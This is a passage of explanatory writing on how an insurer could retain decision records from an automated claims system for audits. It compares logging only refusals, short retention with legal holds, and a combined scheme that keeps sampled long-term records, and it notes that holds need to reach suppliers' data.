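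Recording only high-stakes decisions works well if the insurer can recognise them. The outcome isn't known until the end of a run, so the software has to hold the record temporarily and delete it if the system pays the claim. If only refusals count as high-stakes, even a payment of $400 on a $4,000 claim would leave no record. The auditor would also have no paid claims to compare with the refused ones, and so couldn't tell whether the system treated similar people differently.

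Short retention with a legal hold means deleting records on schedule unless a complaint or lawsuit makes them relevant. This protects most customers' privacy and preserves the records of policyholders who complain quickly, but not of those who take longer, perhaps because they were ill or didn't realise that the refusal was wrong. The insurer should therefore base the retention period on when complaints usually arrive. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the period will generally need to be at least six months.

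A combination is probably better than any one of the four. The insurer could keep sealed records of every claim for 90 days, then keep the refusals and underpayments for as long as customers can dispute them, along with a random 5% of the rest. If underpayments are rare, it would keep about 29,000 long-term records a year instead of 200,000. The auditor could examine almost any disputed decision and would have about 9,000 ordinary claims for comparison.

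A legal hold also has to cover the suppliers' data. If the insurer freezes its own log on Wednesday but doesn't tell the scorer's vendor, the vendor may delete the data behind the 0.82 on its usual schedule. The contract should name someone at each company who can stop the deletion, and specify how quickly they must do it.
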